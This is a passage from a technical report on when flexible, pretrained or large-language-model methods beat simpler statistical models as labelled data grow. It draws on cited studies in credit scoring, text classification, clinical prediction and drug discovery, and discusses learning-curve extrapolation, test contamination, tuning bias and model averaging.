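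A model with a high AUC can still estimate risks inaccurately. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while the average bias of logistic regression was 0.08 points. A bank that needs accurate risk estimates would have to recalibrate TabPFN-3, which takes additional data.

### Where the pretrained model loses

Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, compared TabPFN-3 with boosted trees at telling French words from German ones. They encoded each word as a row of 15 numbers, with a = 1, b = 2 and so on. TabPFN-3 did better with up to 100 words per language, but tuned boosted trees did better from 500, so the crossover lies between 200 and 1,000 labelled words in total. At 10,000 words per language, TabPFN-3 was 88.2% accurate and the best trees were about three percentage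 points better.

A letter's place in the alphabet is almost unrelated to how it behaves in a language, and few synthetic tables are likely to contain a pattern of this kind. The best trees also benefited from treating letters as unordered categories. But trees that received the same ordered numbers as TabPFN-3 overtook it too, so the encoding can't fully explain why TabPFN-3 fell behind.

On handwritten digits, a small convolutional network trained from scratch beat TabPFN-3 at every sample size, with the largest lead when there were few examples. Convolutional networks have knowledge about images built into their design, while TabPFN-3 received 784 separate pixel values and had to learn from the examples how they were related. TabPFN-3 still reached 98.6% accuracy with 2,000 examples per digit and beat boosted trees at every sample size. As with physics-based models, knowledge specific to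 the task can help more than broad knowledge that doesn't fit it.

Grouped data are a more common difficulty in practice. *Beyond IID* finds that trees and conventional neural networks do better than the pretrained models it tested when predicting for a hospital or country absent from the training data. Prior Labs reports that its own system also did worse than RelGNN, a network designed and trained for databases with several linked tables, on data of that kind.

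The benefit also depends on the quality of the pretraining. In the credit study, the pretrained model Mitra had the lowest R² (0.166) of all 27 methods for predicting losses, and the original TabPFN was among the weakest for predicting defaults.

### Language models that need no labels

A general language model can often perform a task from instructions alone. Its learning curve is then flat, as in Ding's study of business tables, and the number of labels a trained method needs to beat it depends on how good the language model is. The invented example from the start of this report, in which the linear regression's error was 60 + 600/n and the flexible learner's was 50 + 3,000/n, shows how strong this dependence is.

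| Language model's error | Linear regression overtakes at | Flexible learner overtakes at |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 120 | 200 |
| 61 | 600 | 273 |
| 55 | never | 600 |
| 51 | never | 3,000 |

A small improvement in the language model can therefore multiply the number of labels needed, or make a simple model useless at any sample size, so thresholds measured with older language models quickly become outdated.

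Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, give the best-known set of thresholds. They compared general models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, with small language models, including BERT and RoBERTa. The small models were fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of the task. The table shows how many labels the best fine-tuned model needed to outperform the best general model, with and without labelled examples in the general model's instructions.

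| Dataset | Task | Classes | Labels needed, no examples | Labels needed, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | positive or negative opinion | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2 | 350 | 500 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a text | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| AG News | news topic | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| TREC | type of question | 6 | 30 | 250 |
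| SNIPS | what a user wants | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| DBPedia | topic of an entry | 14 | 40 | 50 |

Pecher and colleagues give an average of about 100 labels, but that figure pools different models and training methods. In their table, the median is about 195 labels without examples and 340 with them. Tasks with two classes needed far more labels than those with more classes, but the number of classes may not be the reason. All the tasks that require understanding grammar or comparing two texts have two classes, while the tasks with more classes mostly sort texts by subject.

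Results also vary between training runs, so Pecher and colleagues calculated a stricter threshold, at which the fine-tuned model's average score minus one standard deviation exceeds the general model's average plus one standard deviation. When the general model was given no examples, this raised the number of labels needed from 350 to 900 on SST2 and from 4,250 to 6,000 on BoolQ. When it was given examples, the fine-tuned models never met the stricter threshold on CoLA, BoolQ or SNIPS.

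All of these thresholds apply to small models already pretrained on text. A classifier trained from scratch would probably need many more labels. The thresholds would probably be higher with current general models, since the ones tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Ten patients instead of fifty

Medical data are a favourable case for language models, because they contain named measurements about which a great deal has been written. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters on three clinical datasets:

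| Prediction | Patients | With the outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days from sepsis | 1,205 | 191 | 20 |
| Spread of gastric cancer to lymph nodes | 462 | 258 | 8 |
| Which of two types of acute leukaemia | 584 | 72 | 10 |

The researchers put 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes into the language model's instructions and asked it to predict the outcome for another patient. They trained the conventional methods, which included logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and TabPFN, on the same patients. Each test used 400 other patients, and they repeated it with nine training sets of each size.

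With 10 patients, the language models had about the same AUC as the conventional methods with 50, between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the dataset. They were significantly better than every conventional method at 10 and 20 patients for sepsis and gastric cancer, but only at 10 patients for leukaemia. TabPFN did not consistently help at these sample sizes. It was pretrained on synthetic data with no medical content, so its pretraining provides no information about whether high or low values of a blood measurement are dangerous.

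Bigan and Dufour tested where the advantage came from by replacing the names of the measurements with codes, standardising the numbers and calling the outcomes 0 and 1. The language models then did no better than conventional methods. Removing only the units made no difference. Swapping the names of the measurements lowered the AUC for sepsis and leukaemia but hardly changed it for gastric cancer, where values such as "T2" are recognisable as tumour stages without the measurement's name.

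The ten patients seem to have contributed little to the language models' predictions. Depending on the dataset and method, the language models' results varied 2 to 15 times less between training sets than those of conventional methods, which is expected if most of the information came from pretraining. A sample of ten can contain a single death, which leaves logistic regression with almost no information for estimating its coefficients. A fairer simple model for comparison would be an equal-weight score in which a doctor chooses each predictor's sign, because it also uses medical knowledge and needs no training data. Bigan and Dufour, who work for the company TinyPred, did not include one.

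The language models' probabilities were also unusable at first because nearly all were close to 0 or 1. After recalibration on the training patients, the models had about the same squared error as the best conventional methods, which were not recalibrated. The study therefore shows an advantage in ranking patients, but not in estimating individual risks. Both language models are from 2024, so newer ones may rank patients better.

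### Size bands in drug discovery

Chemists often have a few dozen molecules that someone has tested against a biological target, and want to predict which others will be active. Snyder, Vignaux and colleagues (2024), in *The Goldilocks paradigm*, recommend a different method for each range of dataset size:

- below 50 molecules, a few-shot classifier
- from 50 to 240, a pretrained transformer, especially if the molecules are structurally diverse
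- above 240, a classical method such as a support vector machine.

The few-shot classifier trains on many related targets and learns a representation in which active molecules lie close together. For a new target, it separately averages the known active molecules and the known inactive ones, then assigns each new molecule to the nearer average. The transformer, MolBART, learned from molecules written as strings of characters, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on all their targets together. The support vector machine learned each target from that target's data alone.

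The upper boundary has the broadest support. Across 2,401 datasets from the public database ChEMBL, the support vector machine's R² rose with the number of molecules, while MolBART's hardly changed. The two were level at around 240 molecules, but the exact point depends on how diverse the molecules are. The support vector machine, unlike MolBART, did worse on datasets with many different molecular skeletons. MolBART might therefore still do better on a diverse dataset of 300 molecules, and the support vector machine might do better on a uniform one of 150.

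There is much less evidence for the boundary at 50. Snyder and colleagues tested the few-shot classifier on 14 kinases, a family of similar enzymes, and gave it at most 20 molecules:

| Molecules (active + inactive) | AUC, few-shot | AUC, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0.640 | 0.531 |
| 5 + 5 | 0.650 | 0.604 |
| 10 + 10 | 0.684 | 0.645 |

At 20 molecules, the few-shot classifier led the support vector machine in AUC by about half a standard deviation, but was already slightly behind on Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation. It may therefore lose its advantage well before 50 molecules.

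The researchers also trained a small decision rule to pick the best method based on a dataset's size and diversity. It was right for 75% of the held-out kinase datasets. But every dataset used for this rule had at least 20 active and 20 inactive molecules, so the rule provides almost no information about datasets with fewer than 50 molecules either.

In a laboratory test, Snyder and colleagues trained the methods on 18 molecules for the kinase MARK1 and then measured the activity of 13 others, five of which were active. The few-shot classifier identified all five, MolBART three and the support vector machine none. This result is encouraging but rests on five active molecules. On the larger datasets for four other kinases, with 309 to 2,969 molecules, the order was reversed. They acknowledge that kinases resemble one another and have more data than most targets, which should help a method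 that learns from related targets. The study also has no linear model, so its bands can't show when a simple model would be best.

### Has the model already seen the test data?

A model's pretraining data may include the test cases or copies of them. Its score then partly reflects memorisation, and the task-trained model appears to need more observations than it really does. If a language model's true error in the table of invented methods were 65 but memorised answers lowered it to 61, the threshold for linear regression would rise from 120 observations to 600.

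Public text datasets are especially likely to have been in a model's pretraining data. Pecher and colleagues found that general models were much more competitive on datasets that had been part of their pretraining. Llama 3 did about as well as fine-tuned models on SNIPS but much worse on AG News and SST2. Its high score on SNIPS alone doesn't prove contamination, because the task may simply be easy.

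Models that learn only from synthetic tables, such as TabPFN-3, can't have memorised real ones. Two of the models in the credit study were trained on real data, but Baesens and colleagues found little overlap with their test datasets. Both models also did much worse than the best models, so memorisation can't explain the main result. Leaked test data is a bigger problem for time series. Prior Labs cites a forecasting benchmark that flags it in 10% of tasks for one pretrained model and 28% for another.

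Benchmark datasets can still indirectly influence a model trained on synthetic data, because developers may adjust its design until it does well on the datasets they know. To limit this, Prior Labs ranked TabPFN-3 on 274 of the 300 datasets in a collection, leaving out 26 that developers had used while building earlier models.

In chemistry, the same molecule often appears in the data for several targets. Snyder and colleagues divided MolBART's data at random, so a molecule could be in the training data for one kinase and in the test data for a similar one. This is a fair test if chemists want to know what else a familiar molecule does. But a newly invented molecule has no measurements on other targets, so MolBART's advantage on small datasets may be smaller there.

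Bigan and Dufour chose three datasets published between January 2024 and March 2025, after the language models' training data ended (October 2023 for GPT-4o and December 2023 for Llama). These dates matter because the experiment with coded names can't distinguish medical knowledge from memorised records, since hiding the names would block both. Newer language models may have been trained on these datasets, so a repeat of the study would need more recent data or unpublished hospital records.

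## How can one tell on which side of the threshold a dataset lies?

An analyst choosing a method today can train both on the available data and compare them on held-out cases. A comparison on 100 test cases often can't show which method is better, but when the two perform similarly, picking the wrong one makes predictions only slightly worse. Predicting whether more data would reverse the order is harder, because it requires extrapolating two learning curves, and small changes in their shape can move the point where they cross by thousands of observations.

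### Drawing both curves

A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside a random fifth of the data as test cases.
2. From the rest, draw training sets of increasing size, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 observations, up to everything available.
3. Train both methods on the same training sets and score them on the same test cases. At each size, choose settings such as a ridge penalty or tree depth anew, using only the training set.
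4. Repeat the first three steps 20 times or more with new random divisions.
5. Plot each method's average error against training size, and also the average difference between the two, all with their spread.
6. Fit a power law a + b·n^(−c) to each curve, where a is the floor and c the exponent, and calculate where the two fits meet.

The difference between the two models' errors should have its own plot. It varies less than either curve because an unusually hard test set raises both errors. If the outcome is rare, the horizontal axis should show the number of events instead of observations. *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?* (John, Kors and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of events was more strongly related to the speed of learning than the number of observations was. If the relationship between the predictors and the outcome changes over time, the test cases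 should be the most recent ones.

A power law is a reasonable default, but other formulas are possible. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares two simple cases. If a method has to encounter K equally common patterns, the share it has not yet seen after n observations is e^(−n/K), which for 100 patterns is 0.7% after 500 observations. If a few patterns are common and most are rare, the error falls much more slowly, as a power of n.

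With plenty of data, power laws describe real learning curves well. John and colleagues fitted them to 227 curves for lasso logistic regression on American insurance records. At 1,000 events, half of the measured AUCs were between 0.0014 below and 0.0019 above the fitted curve. But the fits used those same AUCs, so this doesn't show how well a power law predicts the AUC with more data.

### Solving for the crossing point

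Suppose the fitted error rates are 0.20 + 2/n for the simple model and 0.18 + 0.8/√n for the flexible learner. Setting them equal and writing x for 1/√n gives

2x² − 0.8x + 0.02 = 0.

The solutions are x = 0.0268 and x = 0.373, which correspond to about 1,390 and 7 observations. Seven is far below any training size tested, so n* is about 1,390.

When students repeated the same fits in Ding's benchmark, their exponents typically varied by 14%. Changing the flexible learner's exponent by that much, from 0.5 to 0.57, lowers the crossing point to about 460 observations, while reducing it to 0.43 raises the crossing point to about 5,100.

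That calculation leaves a and b unchanged, so the altered curves would no longer fit the pilot data. In a real fit, a higher exponent comes with a higher floor. The table shows four curves for the flexible learner, each with an error of 29.3% at 50 observations and 22.0% at 400.

| Exponent (c) | Floor (a) | Error at 100 observations | Crossing point (n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.180 | 26.0% | 1,390 |
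| 0.60 | 0.191 | 25.8% | 2,290 |
| 0.70 | 0.198 | 25.6% | 9,300 |
| 0.75 | 0.201 | 25.6% | never |

These curves differ by at most half a percentage point between 50 and 400 observations. Almost no pilot study could distinguish them, yet they lead to different conclusions about whether the flexible learner will ever beat the simpler model. An analyst should therefore refit the curves to resampled results and report a range for n*.

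Fits to real data can be badly wrong. For logistic regression on a table of 1,000 German borrowers, Ding's fitted exponent was 0.038, which implies that the method would need 2.8 billion rows to reach the target error. Ding flags such figures as unreliable.

One remedy is to take the exponent from other datasets and estimate only a and b. Ding tried this by leaving out one dataset at a time. For boosted trees, random forests and linear models, it lowered the median R² of the fit by at most 0.012. Fixing the exponent makes the fit more stable, but exponents differ between datasets, and a good fit within the observed range doesn't guarantee a good forecast beyond it.

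### What 100 test cases can show

Two methods differ in accuracy only through the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the difference is small, its standard error is about

√(share of such cases / number of test cases).

If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of cases, 100 test cases give the difference in accuracy a standard error of about √(0.1/100), or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval then extends about 6 points in each direction.

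Typical gaps are much smaller. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 126 classification papers from a 2023 conference. The median gap in accuracy was one point, and the median test set had 500 images. In 86% of the papers, they estimated a more than 5% chance that the top-ranked method was not really better than the runner-up. They calculate that detecting a one-point gap takes at least 4,000 test images. The formula above gives a similar answer, since 4,000 cases would reduce the standard error to half a point.

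Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each in turn, makes better use of a small dataset, but the number of cases still limits its precision. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) found that with 100 observations, the cross-validated accuracy of a single model was often 10 percentage points too high or too low. Chance alone would produce errors of about 7 points, even with a fixed model and independent cases. The spread in accuracy across the parts understates this error because their training sets overlap. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars based on that spread were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

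An analyst is most likely to choose the wrong method when the two perform almost equally well, and the wrong choice then does little harm. Suppose the analyst picks whichever method scores higher on 100 test cases, with the standard error of 3.2 points given above. If one method is truly better by one point, the analyst picks the wrong one 38% of the time and loses 0.4 points on average. If the true gap is five points, the error rate falls to 6% and the average loss is 0.3 points. The average loss is at most about 0.54 points, whatever the true gap.

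The two invented curves differ little near the threshold. The flexible learner is worse by 0.3 points at 1,000 observations and better by 0.3 at 2,000, but worse by 4 points at 100. If the comparison is inconclusive, the analyst can reasonably choose the model that is cheaper or easier to check, but would be wrong to publish a claim that one method is better.

### When tuning favours one side

Flexible learners usually have more settings to tune, which gives them more chances to score well by luck. Suppose an analyst tries 20 equally good versions of boosted trees and each score contains independent noise with a standard error of 2 points. The best score will be 3.7 points too high on average, which biases a comparison with a single logistic regression in favor of the trees.

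Varoquaux demonstrated the problem on brain scans. Reversing the labels in every other session left nothing to predict, so the expected accuracy was 50%. Almost 50 common combinations of classifier and preprocessing scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. With only four sessions, one combination reached 71%.

Nested cross-validation removes this bias. An outer loop holds out part of the data, and an inner loop splits the rest to choose the settings. Only the chosen version is then scored on the held-out part. With five outer parts, five inner parts and 20 versions, this takes 505 fits per method, including a final fit for each outer part. Both methods should go through the same procedure and be tuned with similar effort. The scores are still noisy, but they no longer favour the method with more versions.

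Tuning can also make the model itself worse. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed the results of several large tuning studies. In about 10% of runs, tuning ended with settings that did worse on test data than the default settings or the first ones tried. That figure excludes the 38.5% of runs in which tuning hardly improved the test score. They warn that this problem is especially likely with small datasets, so with a few hundred observations, trying a short list of sensible settings may work better than a long search.

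### Forecasts from pilot data

Researchers planning a clinical study may have only 50 or 100 patients, and the sample-size calculators for such studies don't use pilot data. In *Sample size determination via learning-type curves*, Dayimu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2023) proposed modelling the learning curve with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. The process centres on a power law but allows smooth departures from it, and prior distributions keep the power law's floor and exponent within plausible limits.

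They first fitted curves for logistic regression to subsets of 1,978 breast cancer patients. The table shows the estimated exponents, with standard errors in brackets.

| Patients | Least-squares power law | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 (10.1) | 0.67 (0.05) |
| 150 | 0.19 (3.1) | 0.52 (0.07) |
| 450 | 0.53 (0.37) | 0.44 (0.05) |
| 600 | 0.67 (0.31) | 0.64 (0.03) |
| 1,978 | 0.71 (0.07) | 0.68 (0.03) |

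With 100 or 150 patients, least squares gives almost no information about the exponent. The Gaussian process gives far more stable estimates but understates their uncertainty. Its estimates at 450 and 600 patients differ by almost four standard errors, probably because the points on each curve come from repeated draws of the same patients.

A second test used 50 patients from another breast cancer study to forecast the AUC with all 1,640. Least squares predicted 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.23, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. The Gaussian process predicted 0.74 (0.69 to 0.79), close to the actual 0.76. But only about 11% of these patients died within five years, so 50 patients would include five or six deaths, and the Gaussian process's forecast probably depended heavily on its prior.

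Borrowing information from the first study had mixed effects. For survival time, it improved the Gaussian process's forecast from 0.61 to 0.70, when the actual value was 0.69. For five-year survival, it produced an interval from 0.72 to 0.73, which missed the actual value of 0.76. Dayimu and colleagues made these forecasts only for regression models, so they did not test whether the approach can find the sample size at which a flexible method starts to beat a simpler one.

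*Fast and Informative Model Selection using Learning Curve Cross-Validation* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2021) assumes only that gains from more data diminish, which is a weaker assumption than a power law. A straight line through the last two points of a method's error curve then gives the lowest error the method could reach at a larger sample size. If a method's error is 26% at 256 observations and 24% at 512, the line reaches 20% at 1,024. If a rival already achieves 19% at 1,024, the analyst can drop the method without training it further. The full procedure adds a margin for noise.

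Mohr and van Rijn tested the method on 67 datasets, choosing among 200 combinations of classifier and preprocessing. It took 83% as long as five-fold cross-validation and 65% as long as ten-fold. In 90% of cases, the model it chose had an error rate within 1.5 percentage points of the one chosen by ordinary cross-validation. Keeping models that do poorly on small samples is slower but can lead to a better choice. On a dataset about fraudulent websites, one tree-based classifier was the worst with 1,000 or fewer observations and the best with 10,000.

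They also fitted power laws to these curves to forecast how much the best of 17 classifiers would improve if the data doubled. The forecast was within 2.5 percentage points in about half of the cases and within 7 points in 90%. Forecasts of whether the gain would exceed a given threshold were right more than 80% of the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to collect more data, but errors of 2.5 points are too large to locate where the curves of two similar methods cross.

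Newer forecasting methods learn from many past curves what a typical curve looks like. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) applies the approach behind TabPFN to the scaling laws of neural networks. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports forecasts clearly better than those from power laws and an earlier pretrained network, especially when only a small part of the curve is known. But its test used curves of performance over training time, not sample size. For sample size, Yan and colleagues cite evidence that fitted formulas often do no better than picking the method that leads at the last observed point.

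### Curves that rise with more data

All of these forecasts assume that error keeps falling as observations are added. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) reviews cases in which it rises instead. Two examples are peaking and dipping. In peaking, error rises temporarily, as it does in linear discriminant analysis when there are about as many observations as inputs. In dipping, error rises permanently, which can happen when the model can't express the true relationship and training optimises something other than the score of interest.

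Dipping, in which more training data increases a classifier's error, is easy to produce. Suppose a measurement is 0 in healthy people, 1 in 95% of sick people and −30 in the other 5%. A nearest-centroid classifier assigns each person to the group whose average is closer to their measurement. With five training cases per group, the sample usually doesn't include the rare value, so the sick group's average is 1 and the classifier is right about almost everyone. With more data, the sick group's average approaches −0.55, so the classifier assigns people with a value of 1 to the healthy group. If the groups are equally large, the expected error rises from 13% with five cases per group to 35% with 50, and approaches 47.5% as the training set grows further.

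Yan and colleagues counted ill-behaved learning curves in their database LCDB 1.1. Nearly all curves had appeared well-behaved in an earlier version, but that version contained only a quarter as many training sizes and could miss narrow peaks. The table shows the share of significantly ill-behaved curves for some of the methods across 265 datasets with unscaled inputs.

| Method | Ill-behaved curves |
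|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

Chance alone could produce rates of up to 5%, so the rates for logistic regression and the tree methods give little cause for concern. Some of the neural network's peaks arose because the software trains on small batches, and at certain training sizes the last batch contained only one or a few observations. Standardising the inputs removed these peaks and reduced the network's ill-behaved share to 16.6%. All methods used default settings, so tuned methods might behave better.

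A peak in one method's error can make the lead change several times. With 60 inputs, linear discriminant analysis might beat a random forest at 30 observations, lose to it near 60, lead again at 200 and fall behind for good at 5,000. An analyst who tested only 30 and 60 would conclude that the forest had already taken a permanent lead. Testing several sizes around the number of inputs can reveal such a peak, and the analyst can then fit the power law only to larger sizes. Yan and colleagues found that power laws typically had more than ten times the squared error on curves that rose somewhere.

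### Averaging the two models instead

An analyst who is unsure which model is better doesn't have to choose. The combined prediction is

simple prediction + w · (flexible prediction − simple prediction),

where w runs from 0 to 1. The weight with the lowest expected squared error is

w = ½ + (E_simple − E_flexible)/(2D),

where the two E's are the models' mean squared errors on new cases and D is the mean squared difference between their predictions. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the analyst uses 0 or 1. At the crossing point, w is exactly one half.

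The table applies this to the regression example from the start of this report, with errors of 60 + 600/n and 50 + 3,000/n. It assumes both models are least-squares fits to the same sample, so they share part of their estimation error.

| Observations | Weight on flexible learner | Linear regression | Flexible learner | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 66.0 | 80.0 | 62.6 |
| 240 | 0.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 57.3 |
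| 1,000 | 0.80 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| 6,000 | 0.96 | 60.1 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

The combination helps most at the crossing point, where choosing between the models is hardest. The analyst must estimate w from predictions for cases that neither model trained on, which is called stacking. The estimate need not be precise, because an error in w adds only D times its square to the squared error. With 240 training observations and 100 further cases for estimating w, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.17. This would raise the combination's error from 57.3 to about 57.9, still well below 62.5.

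Another option is to build the simple model into the fit. Ordinary ridge regression shrinks weights towards zero, but it can shrink them towards any baseline weights β₀ instead:

β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + λβ₀).

The baseline could be equal weights or weights chosen by an expert. If the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated, each weight fitted to n observations is n/(n + λ) times the least-squares estimate plus λ/(n + λ) times the baseline. With λ = 100, the least-squares estimate's share is a third at 50 observations, half at 100 and 90% at 900. One can choose λ by cross-validation.

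Boosted trees can similarly start from the predictions of a logistic regression instead of a constant, so that each tree corrects the errors that remain. With no trees, the model is the logistic regression itself. The analyst chooses the number of trees by cross-validation, and on a small dataset that number may be zero.
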